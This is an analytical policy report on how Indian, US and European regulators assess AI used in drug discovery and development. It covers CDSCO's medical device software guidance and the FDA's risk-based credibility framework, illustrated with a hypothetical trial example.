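Clinical trials provide evidence only from the first human dose onwards. Before that, volunteers depend on laboratory and animal results, and a trial can reveal a serious harm only after someone has suffered it. In August 2025 the American company Schrödinger, which designs drugs with physics-based software, stopped a phase 1 cancer trial after two treatment-related deaths, IntuitionLabs reports. Insilico tested rentosertib in animals before giving it to people. If a company offered a model's prediction in place of such a test, the volunteers' safety would depend on the model, and CDSCO would need evidence that the model was credible for that purpose.

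Trials also miss rare harms. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 100 has a 58% chance (0.99 to the power of 54) of not appearing among the 54 patients who took rentosertib in phase 2a. Trials of conventional drugs have the same limitation, so this is an argument for larger trials and monitoring after approval rather than for rules about AI.

The argument fails when AI shapes the trial itself. If software selects the patients or measures the outcome, a flaw in it could distort the comparison that is supposed to catch mistakes.

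### How often AI-derived drugs succeed

Special rules would make more sense if AI-derived drugs turned out to be unusually dangerous. The most widely cited figures on their trial results come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, which covered 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 compounds in that analysis succeeded in phase 1 (about 87%) and four of ten in phase 2 (40%).

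These samples are tiny, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 68% to 97% for phase 1 and from 12% to 74% for phase 2. The phase 1 result still looks better than the historical range of 40% to 65% cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Whether the phase 2 result is an improvement depends on the baseline. The same review puts the historical average at about 40%, which would mean no improvement, while the data company PitchBook uses an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

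One explanation for the pattern is that the two phases test different things. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI is good at producing well-behaved molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 fits this explanation. In a 28-day trial with 91 adults, it met its safety goal but did not relieve itch or inflammation.

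The sample is also far from random. It mixes newly designed molecules with old drugs put to new uses, whose safety was often already known. It comes from specialist AI companies and leaves out much of the work at large drug firms. Critics cited in the cancer review add that most AI programmes stick to familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The high phase 1 success rate may therefore partly reflect companies' cautious choices.

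A newer count shows that the evidence is still thin. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a 2026 conference abstract by Haque and Sai-Palm, found 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials as of December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Sixty had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2, though completing a trial doesn't mean the drug succeeded in it. Eight is fewer than the ten phase 2 results in the older analysis, so the two studies must define their categories differently.

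AI-derived drugs have almost no phase 3 record. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). So far, these drugs do not seem more dangerous than others in early trials, and they seem to fail in phase 2 about as often or slightly less often. The panel therefore has little reason to propose extra safety studies for them as a class.

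### Peptris and the state of AI drug discovery in India

India's AI-designed drugs are at an earlier stage. Peptris Technologies, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2019, uses its platform to design new molecules and find new uses for old ones. The company says it reached a late preclinical stage in about 18 months instead of more than four years, according to CNA's *'AI lowers the capital needed'* (2026). The claimed time is close to Insilico's figure for rentosertib.

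In October 2026 the government's Technology Development Board agreed to put ₹86 crore (860 million rupees) towards a ₹172 crore Peptris project, as Hindustan Times' *Ministry of Science signs MoU with Peptris* reported. The money is debt that can convert into shares. It will support four drug candidates, for muscle disorders and cancer, hair loss, nerve damage and diabetes. All four still need preclinical development before human trials.

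In Business Standard's *AI makes mark in drug discovery in India*, Peptris's chief executive had earlier predicted that the company's technology would cut the cost of the preclinical phase from $700 million to $400,000. The new project's budget averages ₹43 crore per candidate, or more than $4 million, and covers only part of that phase. This would be over ten times the forecast, though still cheap by the industry's standards.

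Peptris's most advanced programme seems to be an old diabetes drug that it has matched to Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Mint's *Lab Rats series* reports that Peptris has licensed the drug to Revio Therapeutics and that the FDA has given it orphan status, which brings incentives for developing treatments for rare diseases. Much of the safety evidence for a repurposed drug comes from its earlier use in patients.

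Noubar Afeyan, the co-founder of Moderna, told CNA that AI will not fix India's lack of preclinical and clinical capacity. He is hardly a sceptic of the technology, since his investment firm, Flagship Pioneering, founded the AI drug developer Generate:Biomedicines. Rentosertib's schedule supports his view. Discovery took 18 months by Insilico's account, but human testing began in 2021 and approval is unlikely before 2029. Even if AI had made discovery instant, patients would still have had to wait about eight years for the trials. To get through those years, an Indian company would also need animal laboratories, trial sites and experienced investigators, which faster drug design does not provide.

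## India's July 2026 guidance on medical device software

CDSCO already has one detailed text on AI, though it covers software for medical care rather than drugs. The *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) explains what manufacturers and importers need to submit to sell such software in India. It is the best available guide to what CDSCO asks about an AI model when it has clear legal power to ask.

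CDSCO released the guidance with a circular dated 21 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026). Koul wrote in September that the guidance came "just a month" before the announcement of the expert panel, but by then the circular was more than eight weeks old. The guidance still seemed to be the current version on 20 November, when Legal 500's *India's Medical Device Regime* (2026) reviewed the year's changes.

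The guidance creates no new law. A February 2020 government notification had already brought all medical devices, including software, under the Drugs and Cosmetics Act, as MedTech Spectrum's *Software Becomes a Device* (2026) explains. CDSCO describes the guidance as a record of "current practices" and tells readers to rely on the Act and the Medical Devices Rules, 2017 for legal purposes. CDSCO would presumably have to base any refusal on those too, but it is likely to question a company that leaves out anything requested in the guidance.

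### The test of medical purpose

Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The main purposes are diagnosing, preventing, monitoring and treating disease or injury. Others include investigating or supporting a process in the body, sustaining life and contraception. According to a note, predicting a disease or "pathological condition" may also count. The definition applies whether the software runs on a phone, a hospital computer or a cloud server.

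CDSCO infers the manufacturer's intention from the label, the instructions and the advertising. A pulse-reading app sold for fitness would therefore need no licence, but the same app would be a medical device if another company advertised it for detecting an irregular heartbeat.

According to National Law Review, the exclusions apply to functions rather than whole products. A hospital system that handles admissions, appointments and bills is outside the rules, but it may become a medical device if its developer adds a function that analyses scans to help with diagnosis. CDSCO also excludes software for storing and sending data, simple search and teaching, as well as software that companies use to design, test or make medical devices. Wellness apps are exempt as long as they don't refer to disease.

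### Four risk classes, and one example

Devices fall into four classes, from A (low risk) to D (high risk). State regulators license the manufacture of classes A and B, while CDSCO licenses classes C and D and all imports. Software that controls a piece of equipment is in the same class as that equipment.

For software that works on its own, CDSCO uses a matrix with two scales. One is the seriousness of the patient's condition. A critical condition is life-threatening, urgent or in need of major treatment. A serious one progresses at a moderate pace and is often curable, and a non-serious one is slow, predictable and manageable. The other scale is the importance of the software's information to the medical decision:

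- If people will act on the information straight away to treat or diagnose, the software is class D for a critical condition, C for a serious one and B for a non-serious one.
- If the information guides the next test or treatment, or picks up early signs of disease, the classes are C, B and A.
- If it only sets out options or gathers background, they are B, A and A.

Suppose a company sells a program that reads lung scans from people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and predicts whose breathing will get worse quickly, so that a specialist can decide whether to change the treatment. The disease is incurable and life-threatening, so it counts as critical. The prediction guides treatment but does not trigger it, so the program would be class C and an Indian manufacturer would need a licence from CDSCO. If the program diagnosed the disease by itself, it would be class D.

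CDSCO confirms each product's class and publishes a list of software it has classified. It may treat a serious condition as critical if the software is for people without medical training who have no specialist to help them.

### What CDSCO asks about an AI model

The applicant must say whether the software follows fixed rules or uses machine learning, and whether it keeps learning after release. CDSCO also asks whether the software can affect treatment autonomously, works under a user's supervision, or only advises. The applicant should state the limits of the output and how much of the decision remains with the doctor.

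For an AI model, the applicant must disclose the make-up of the data used for training, validation and testing, including the patients' demographics, where the data came from and how varied the cases were. It must also say whether the data are real or synthetic (artificially generated), and should document why it chose them.

The applicant must then provide evidence on bias and on how well the model performs in groups relevant to India, but CDSCO sets no numerical threshold for either. If the lung program predicted decline well in men and poorly in women, for example, the company would have to address the difference.

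If a model was trained or validated abroad, the guidance requires the company to justify using it in Indian clinics. The company "may" supplement foreign results with a study in a representative Indian population, so a good argument could be enough without one. MedTech Spectrum calls India-specific evidence "a submission requirement", which is stronger than the guidance's wording.

That option is narrower for new kinds of software. If CDSCO has already approved something similar, the applicant compares the two products point by point, including their algorithms and training data. If it hasn't, the company normally needs permission for a clinical investigation, a study of the device in people. CDSCO can grant an exemption only if there is no evidence or "theoretical possibility" that the software will perform differently in Indians. A model trained only on foreign patients seems unlikely to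 meet that standard, so a new imported model may well need an Indian study.

### Changes and monitoring after sale

Developers often retrain AI models, and a new version may do worse than the old one. CDSCO's answer is the Algorithm Change Protocol, a written plan for changing the software without making it unsafe. It may have five parts:

1. A data plan covers how the company will collect and check new data.
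2. A performance plan sets the measures, the targets and how often to test.
3. A retraining plan gives the aims and methods of retraining, and its possible effects on the software's purpose.
4. An update plan covers what triggers an update, how the company will test it and how users will hear about it.
5. A rollback plan says when and how to go back to an earlier version.

The protocol is optional and doesn't authorise changes in advance. Even if a change follows an approved protocol, the company must seek approval if it is major or notify the regulator if it is minor. Retuning the lung program would be a minor change if its performance stayed within the validated range. Adding blood tests as a new type of input would be a major change, as would claiming that the program can also predict who will respond to a drug. In the United States, the FDA can authorise planned changes to a device in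 advance, so the American version of the protocol saves companies more time.

Once the software is on sale, the company should watch continuously for bias, drift and hallucination. Drift is a loss of accuracy over time, for example because hospitals buy new scanners or treat a different mix of patients. CDSCO defines a hallucination as false or fabricated data that an AI model produces with high confidence. The guidance does not explain how to measure hallucinations or how many are acceptable.

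The monitoring plan should also cover error rates, signs of harm and user feedback, and the company should collect evidence from Indian hospitals and clinics. After learning of a suspected unexpected serious adverse event, the company has 15 days to report it.

### What changed from the 2025 draft

On 21 October 2025, CDSCO published a draft for comment, also titled *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software*. The draft already contained the risk matrix, the disclosure of method and autonomy, and the five parts of the Algorithm Change Protocol. CDSCO added most of the demands about data and performance in India later.

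| Subject | Draft, October 2025 | Final version, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of software | Two: software as a medical device, and software in one | One term for both |
| Medical purpose | Open-ended list that includes prediction | The list in the Rules, with a note that prediction may count |
| Training data | Document the choice of data | Also disclose its make-up and origin, and whether it is synthetic |
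| Bias | A possible harm to monitor | Also evidence on performance in groups relevant to India |
| Models trained abroad | No specific requirement | Justify their use in India |
| Drift and hallucination | No specific requirement | Monitor after sale |
| Wellness apps | No explicit exclusion | Excluded |
| List of software components | No requirement | Keep one and update it |

The Medical Technology Association of India, an industry group, had asked for more clarity on clinical evaluation and algorithm changes, according to Sakshi Post's *Industry bodies welcome CDSCO's draft guidance on medical device software*. CDSCO left the protocol for algorithm changes almost as it was but added examples of major and minor changes.

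The final version came nine months after the draft. Consultation on guidance for AI in drug applications might take about as long, but the first draft would probably be harder to write. For devices, CDSCO could write down how it already handled applications, but it has no published practice for AI evidence about drugs.

### Would drug discovery software count?

CDSCO has not said how the test of medical purpose applies to software for drug discovery. The answers below are analysis, not its position.

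A molecule generator would almost certainly fall outside the rules, because it does not diagnose or treat anyone. Its output may become a treatment years later, but the drug would then be the regulated product. The final guidance also excludes software that companies use to design medical devices, treating a design tool as separate from the product. That exclusion doesn't mention drugs, but the same reasoning applies to them.

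A **toxicity predictor** would probably not count as medical device software, though it is a slightly harder case because of the note about prediction. The note covers predicting a disease or condition "of humans and/or animals", but a model that estimates whether a compound will disturb the heart's rhythm predicts a property of the compound before anyone has taken it. The answer would change if a hospital used a similar model to estimate one patient's risk of liver damage before prescribing a drug, because the guidance lists supporting the safe use of a medicine as a way of guiding treatment.

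A **tool that selects trial patients** is the most likely of the three to count as a medical device, depending on what it does. CDSCO excludes simple searches, such as one for patients over 60 with a certain diagnosis. But a program that predicts which patients will get worse quickly is making much the same prediction as the class C lung program. The guidance has no general exclusion for research software, and the prediction helps decide who may receive an experimental drug, though the developer could argue that the purpose is research rather than care. If CDSCO treated the program as a device, the sponsor might need permission for it as well as for the drug trial.

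Even then, a device licence would show only that the program predicts decline accurately enough for its stated use. A drug reviewer would still have to judge how far the trial's result applies to other patients.

### The earlier guidelines on research ethics

The July 2026 software guidance links to the *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare*, which the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the country's leading body for medical research, published in 2023. These guidelines cover some of the research that the device rules leave out. They name drug discovery as one use of AI and set out ten principles, including safety, data privacy, accountability, data quality and validity, with advice for developing, validating and using AI tools.

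They apply to AI tools for health research that involves people or their biological data. Insilico's target-finding software would probably be covered if a company used it in India, because it analysed measurements from patients' lung tissue. Insilico's molecule generator would probably not be covered, because it worked from the structure of a protein.

The guidelines are voluntary and concern ethics rather than the evidence a company needs to get a drug approved. But ICMR wrote them partly for ethics committees, which could already use them to ask a drug trial's sponsor how its software picks patients.

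### What would carry over to drug evidence

If the panel wanted to write questions for drug applications that rely on AI, it could borrow some from the software guidance. The table is again this report's own analysis.

| Requirement for device software | Use in a drug application |
|---|---|
| Statement of intended use | Carries over, as a statement of the question the model answers |
| Method, version and limits of the output | Carries over |
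| Make-up and origin of the data | Carries over, though a toxicity model's data describe compounds rather than patients |
| Evidence on bias | Carries over for models of patients; for toxicity models, the equivalent is accuracy across chemical families |
| Justification for models trained abroad | Carries over for models of patients, but matters much less for chemical predictions |
| Algorithm Change Protocol | Useful if the model stays in use, as in a long trial |
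| Monitoring for drift | Same |
| Licence, label, complaints and recalls | Assume a product on sale |

The first row is probably the most useful. The FDA's draft framework for AI in drug applications starts from a similar idea, the context of use, which is a model's role and scope in answering a particular question.

Most of the monitoring rules don't fit a prediction that a company makes once, about one compound, for one application, because that prediction can't drift, even if it is wrong. The rules fit better when a model measures patients' scans throughout a 52-week trial. If the developer updated the model halfway through, the first and last scans would come from different versions, and a change in the software could look like an effect of the drug. The sponsor could fix the version for the whole trial or plan any changes in advance, as the protocol does for devices.

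The risk matrix would be poorly suited to drug evidence because it depends on how ill the patient is, and the first people to take a new drug are often healthy volunteers. CDSCO's description of a non-serious situation includes people who "may not always be patients", so a model used to protect volunteers could fall in the lowest row, where the highest possible class is B. Yet a volunteer could die if a company skipped an animal study because of a wrong prediction. CDSCO would need a different scale for drug evidence, based on how much a decision relies on the model and what happens if the model is wrong.

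## The FDA's draft framework for judging AI models

In January 2025 the FDA published *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft guidance document for drug companies. Its core is a method for rating an AI model by how much a decision relies on it and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Like CDSCO's software guidance, the FDA guidance is not legally binding, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

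### Drug discovery is out of scope

The FDA's draft covers AI models that produce information or data to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Companies may use such models in nonclinical studies, trials, manufacturing or safety monitoring after approval. The draft explicitly excludes drug discovery, the subject of the Indian panel, although the FDA acknowledges in a footnote that a drug's life cycle generally includes discovery. The draft also excludes AI that only makes a company more efficient, for example by drafting an application, as long as the use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

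The FDA gives no reason for leaving out discovery, but it is probably because a compound produced by a discovery model still has to pass the usual tests, as rentosertib did. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on the draft at the FDA, said that predicting how a protein folds is out of scope, but that the FDA "will want to know" if a trial measures success with a biological marker derived by AI (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*).

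Whether the draft applies depends on how a company uses a model, so it can cover one use of a model and not another. The Bengaluru start-up's model, for example, predicts whether a compound will disturb the heart's rhythm. The draft doesn't apply if the start-up uses the model to decide which of 200 designs to make, because that is discovery, but it does apply if the start-up includes the model's prediction in a trial application as evidence of safety. The FDA lists reducing the number of animal toxicity studies among the uses the draft would cover.

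If the Indian panel followed this approach, it would have almost nothing to say about discovery itself.

### The experience behind the draft

The FDA had seen plenty of AI evidence before it wrote the draft. Its drug centre, the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), drew on over 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. It also drew on an expert workshop in December 2022 and over 800 comments on a 2023 discussion paper about AI in drug development. (When the FDA announced the draft, it attributed those comments to two papers, the other being about manufacturing.)

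By June 2026, the FDA's centres for drugs and biological products had received more than 1,000 such submissions, up from one in 2016, FDA official Anindita Saha told a conference covered by Eglovitch (2026) in *DIA*. Most concerned cancer. In trials, companies used AI to set endpoints, select patients and predict outcomes.

CDSCO has no comparable published record, and it can't easily learn from the FDA's. Saha said that some of the information is confidential and that the FDA is still working out how to share the rest.

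### Steps 1 to 3: the question, the context of use and the risk

The framework has seven steps. The FDA adapted the ideas in the first three from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices, and illustrates them with an imaginary product, Drug A.

Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the results showed that some people were at low risk. For the next trial, the sponsor wants to use an AI model to identify those people so they can go home.

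**Step 1** is to define the question of interest, meaning the specific question, decision or concern the model addresses. For Drug A, the question is which participants are at low enough risk not to need hospital monitoring.

**Step 2** is to define the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. The sponsor describes what it will model, how it will use the output, and whether it will also use other evidence to answer the question. Drug A's model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and sorts them into low-risk and high-risk groups. These groupings are the only basis for deciding which participants go home.

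**Step 3** is to assess model risk. The FDA defines this as the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that could do harm. It has two parts:

- Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to all the other evidence on the question.
- Decision consequence is the significance of the harm if the decision is wrong. The FDA recommends considering both how severe the harm could be and how likely it is.

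The sponsor rates the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision separately, and model risk rises with either. Drug A's model is high risk because both are high. Its output alone determines which participants are sent home, and a participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction without proper treatment nearby.

Unlike CDSCO's risk matrix for medical software, this scale also applies to healthy volunteers. If they took part in Drug A's trial, the consequence of a wrong decision would still be high.

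The ratings depend on judgement, though, and the FDA offers no formula. Sponsors make the first assessment, and they have an interest in a low rating. As a safeguard, the FDA urges sponsors to discuss the rating with the agency before they carry out the checks.

### Step 4: the credibility plan

The FDA defines credibility as trust, established by collecting evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. In **step 4**, the sponsor plans how to collect that evidence. The higher the model risk, the stricter the performance targets should be and the more detail the FDA may request, from very little for some low-risk models to everything on its list and more for a high-risk model like Drug A's.

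The FDA stops its example after step 3 because the right checks depend on the details of each drug programme. The table continues the example, using the FDA's list of what a plan should contain. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the plan | What Drug A's sponsor might file |
|---|---|
| Model | Inputs such as age, weight and liver tests; the risk score it produces; the type of model; how the sponsor chose the inputs and why the method suits the question |
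| Development data | 800 participants from three earlier trials, 40 of whom had the reaction; 600 to train the model and 200 to compare versions of it; how doctors decided what counted as a reaction |
| Training | Learning method and settings; steps to stop the model learning quirks of the training data; any pre-trained model and its data; a record of software versions |
| Test data | 400 participants from a fourth trial at other hospitals, 20 of whom had the reaction; an explanation of how the sponsor kept them separate from the development data |
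| Performance | Measures of accuracy with confidence intervals, and the target the model must meet |
| Limits | Possible biases, groups with too few participants, and checks for errors in the code |

The separate test data matter most because a model can do well on the people it learned from and badly on others. The FDA therefore wants the final test to use data the model has never seen, and suggests taking them from a different trial or health system. The sponsor must also explain why the test data suit the context of use. If the fourth trial enrolled only people under 50 and the new trial will include 70-year-olds, a good result would be weak evidence that the model will work in the new trial.

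Suppose the sponsor also sets a target in advance of showing, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the people the model classifies as low risk will have the reaction. The FDA sets no such threshold.

### Steps 5 to 7: testing the model and deciding whether it is good enough

In **step 5**, the sponsor carries out the plan. Everyone in the fourth trial stayed in hospital, so the sponsor knows who had the reaction and can check how the model would have classified each participant.

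| | Had the reaction | No reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says low risk | 1 | 239 | 240 |
| Model says high risk | 19 | 141 | 160 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The FDA lists several measures that the sponsor could calculate from these results:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of reactions that the model caught: 19 of 20, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%.
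- **Specificity** is the share of people without a reaction whom the model correctly called low risk: 239 of 380, or 63%.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of low-risk predictions that were right: 239 of 240, or 99.6%.

The last figure is less impressive than it sounds. Only 5% of participants had the reaction, so sending everyone home would have been right 95% of the time. Safety depends on the reaction rate among people classified as low risk, which was one in 240, or 0.4%. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, so the model misses its 1% target. If the new trial sent 300 people home, the sponsor should expect one or two reactions outside hospital but could not rule out about seven.

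More data would help, but even if the model missed no reactions, the sponsor's test would have to include about 370 people classified as low risk to bring the upper limit below 1%.

In **step 6**, the sponsor describes the results and any departures from the plan in a credibility assessment report. For example, the report should include the fact that the sponsor left out one hospital's patients because the hospital used a different blood test. The sponsor agrees with the FDA on whether to submit the report or keep it ready for an inspection.

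**Step 7** is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. Either the sponsor or the FDA can conclude that it isn't. The FDA lists five possible outcomes, which for Drug A might look like this:

1. The sponsor reduces the model's influence by adding other evidence, such as a blood test after the dose.
2. It tests the model more rigorously or adds more development data.
3. It adds controls to reduce the risk, such as requiring participants to stay near the hospital.
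4. It changes the modelling approach.
5. It accepts that the model is not credible enough for this use, and drops or revises the context of use. All participants might stay in hospital again.

### The same model with less influence

If the sponsor chooses the first remedy, participants whom the model classifies as low risk stay for eight hours. They then have a blood test and see a doctor, and either result can keep them in hospital overnight.

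The decision consequence is still high, because sending the wrong person home is as dangerous as before and the FDA rates consequence without regard to how the sponsor uses the model. But the model's influence has fallen, perhaps to low, which would make the model risk medium. The FDA also assigns medium risk in its other example, a camera system that checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume would be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the camera system's AI has little influence.

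| Use of Drug A's model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone who goes home | High | High | High |
| One of three checks before anyone goes home | Low | High | Medium |
| Helps plan night staffing while everyone stays in hospital | – | – | Probably out of scope |

The FDA does not specify what a medium-risk model requires, except that the work should match the risk. The sponsor could reasonably ask for a looser target for the model on its own and describe the model in less detail. If the eight-hour check caught four out of five reactions that the model missed, the upper limit of 2.3% would fall to about 0.5%, which is within the original target.

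However, the sponsor would need evidence that the check catches those reactions, and it has few cases to learn from. Where a person takes part in the decision, the FDA also wants sponsors to test how well the people and the AI perform together. This is sensible because a doctor who always agreed with the model would not reduce its influence. The sponsor also gives up part of the benefit, because everyone now spends at least eight hours in hospital.

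This may be the most useful part of the framework for CDSCO. A reviewer who doubts a model can ask for a second source of evidence rather than having to accept or reject the model. For the start-up's heart prediction, that evidence could be an ordinary laboratory test.

### Models that change over time

For drug applications, the FDA usually assesses a result that a model produced at one point in time. But some models, especially in manufacturing, stay in use for years. Their performance can get worse when the inputs change, and some models adapt without anyone deliberately changing them.

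For these cases the FDA recommends what it calls life cycle maintenance. The company should keep measuring the model's performance on a schedule based on the model risk, with set triggers for retesting. In manufacturing, the company keeps the detailed maintenance plan in the factory's quality system and puts a summary in the marketing application. After a significant change, it may have to repeat some of the steps, including retraining and retesting. If the change affects the model's performance, the company should report it under the normal rules for changes to an approved drug.

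In the vial example, a new camera might produce brighter images than those in the model's training data. The manufacturer would test the model on the new images before relying on it.

Henderson (2026), in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, warns companies not to assume they can use the predetermined change control plan, the FDA's advance approval of planned updates, because it covers only devices. But the draft offers something similar for manufacturing. In its marketing application, a company can propose a plan for future changes and agree with the FDA which of them it can make without filing anything first.

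### Early advice from the FDA

The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss their plans before they run the tests. For a first discussion, a sponsor needs only the question, the context of use, the risk rating and an outline of the proposed checks. It can raise these at an ordinary meeting about its drug or through one of several specialist programmes. Sponsors in India can already request a pre-submission meeting under the NDCT Rules, so CDSCO could hold similar discussions without a new procedure.

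One FDA programme lets developers ask the agency to qualify an AI tool for drug development, such as an algorithm that evaluates patients. A similar voluntary assessment would fit CDSCO's promise to free research from permissions.

### Objections from industry and researchers

The FDA received more than 100 comments on the draft, according to *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025). The drug industry's lobby groups supported the risk-based approach and the decision to leave out AI used for internal efficiency. Most of their complaints were about how the framework would work in practice.

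The biotechnology group BIO wanted the FDA to state that models with little or no risk need neither a credibility plan nor a report. The draft partly meets this request, since the FDA may ask for very little in such cases. A full exemption would save work, but companies rate their own models first, so if a company rated its model's risk too low, a reviewer would have no report to check.

Many sponsors use a vendor's model and cannot see how it works, yet the FDA wants them to describe any pre-trained model and the data used to train it. BIO asked for a way to give the FDA this information while protecting vendors' secrets. Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) discusses what the draft means for contracts with AI suppliers. A sponsor could negotiate access to this information in its contract, but a small company may lack the bargaining power. Even without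 access, it can test the model on its own independent data. India's panel would face the same problem if Indian start-ups relied on foreign models.

**Generative AI.** The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit, asked how the FDA would use the framework to evaluate generative AI. The FDA's definition of AI is broad enough to include generative AI, but the measures the agency lists, such as sensitivity, suit a model that sorts people into groups. These measures are harder to apply to a model that writes free text.

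The FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI medical devices in August 2026. It proposed testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test clinicians, first with benchmarks of knowledge and safety and then with evidence from realistic clinical conditions, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper covers devices rather than drugs and does not commit the FDA to anything.

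The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy noted that the draft's examples concern harm to patients, rather than harm to the information behind a regulatory decision. If an AI model that measures lung scarring in a trial exaggerates the improvement, no participant gets hurt, but the FDA might approve a drug that doesn't work. The draft's definition of decision consequence seems wide enough to cover this, since an ineffective drug harms the patients who later take it, but an example would have made that clear.

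At the June 2026 conference, Saha said the FDA had "heard loud and clear that industry wants practical examples". In *A former AI regulator, now in industry* (Trang, 2026), Fakhouri, who left the FDA in 2025, said the agency deliberately kept the guidance vague so that it would be flexible, but companies read it in the most conservative way because they fear inspections.

Fakhouri described a large drug company that wanted to use Anthropic's Claude to translate code between programming languages. The company tried to validate Claude under software guidance last updated in 2002, which had led companies in the past to take a screenshot of every click. Fakhouri called this "insane" for a tool that may give a different answer each time. Her new employer, Parexel, sells companies advice on such questions, so it benefits from the confusion. But she also wants the FDA to publish more worked examples,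 which would presumably reduce the need for consultants.

M. Khair ElZarrad, who used to lead CDER's medical policy office and now works for the drug company BridgeBio, argues that guidance on AI can't keep pace with the science and would rather the FDA focused on principles than on the context of use (Borfitz, 2026, *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI*). The FDA and the European regulator had already jointly issued ten broad principles in January 2026.

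ElZarrad is right that technical details age quickly. The lists of measures and training settings in step 4 are more likely to become outdated than the context of use, since asking what a model is for and what happens if it is wrong makes as much sense for a 2026 model as for a 2016 one. Principles alone would also leave Drug A's sponsor unsure what to file, a problem companies already complain about. CDSCO could put the definitions and the risk rating in its main guidance, and keep technical lists and worked examples in an annex that it updates more often.

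### Still a draft in December 2026

The FDA does not appear to have finalised the guidance by early December 2026. The US health department's guidance database lists it as a draft, and Henderson noted in 2026 that it was still a draft more than a year after comments closed in April 2025. On 9 November, Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) was still advising companies to prepare for "evolving frameworks" from the FDA. CDER's published agenda can't confirm the guidance's status because it covers new and revised guidance rather than drafts awaiting a final version. In July, CDER added a planned guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to Eglovitch's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (2026). That guidance might address problems like the one over Claude.

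The FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer both left in 2026, which mainly affected the agency's internal use of AI. Its policy on how companies use AI had not changed by late July, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* Since 16 November 2026, the FDA has used "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" in its public documents because of a presidential order. The new term covers the same technology, according to the agency's main page on the subject (FDA, 2026).

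Companies tend to follow FDA guidance even in draft form. Some drafts stay drafts for years or never become final, but the industry still treats them as a sign of what the agency expects, as a lawyer explains in Troutman's *Navigating FDA's 2025 AI Guidance* (2025). While a draft is pending, the FDA can still enforce its older rules. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and manufacturing procedures. When inspectors found gaps, company representatives reportedly said they had not known of the requirements because the AI had not flagged them, according to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026).

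The FDA's AI guidance would become final in February 2028 if it took as long as the agency's guidance on software that accompanies prescription drugs. The FDA published that guidance as a draft in September 2023 and finalised it 37 months later, in October 2026 (Akin, *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*, 2026). If the Indian panel moved as fast as the 2013 committee on clinical trials, CDSCO would be issuing its own main orders at about the same time as the final FDA guidance, so the panel will probably have to work from the American draft.

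## The European approach and the ten principles shared with the FDA

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the European Union. Its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) covers a medicine's life from discovery, which the FDA's draft leaves out, to monitoring after approval. Like the FDA's draft, it isn't binding.

EMA rates a use of a model as "high patient risk" if an error could affect someone's safety, and as "high regulatory impact" if the model has a substantial effect on a regulator's decision. Software that sets doses in an early trial could endanger patients but have little effect on the final approval. The second rating covers the problem that the Duke-Margolis Institute raised about the FDA's examples, since a model that distorts the evidence can be rated high-impact even if it injures nobody.

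### The passage on drug discovery

The EMA devotes one short paragraph to drug discovery, where it writes that AI use "can be low regulatory impact if non-optimal performance only affects the developer". It doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that most bad compounds fail in the laboratory, at the company's expense.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2023) said that using AI in drug discovery may be low risk because poor performance "often mainly affects the sponsor". The final version uses "if" to make that reason a condition, so a company has to consider whether a poor result would affect anyone else.

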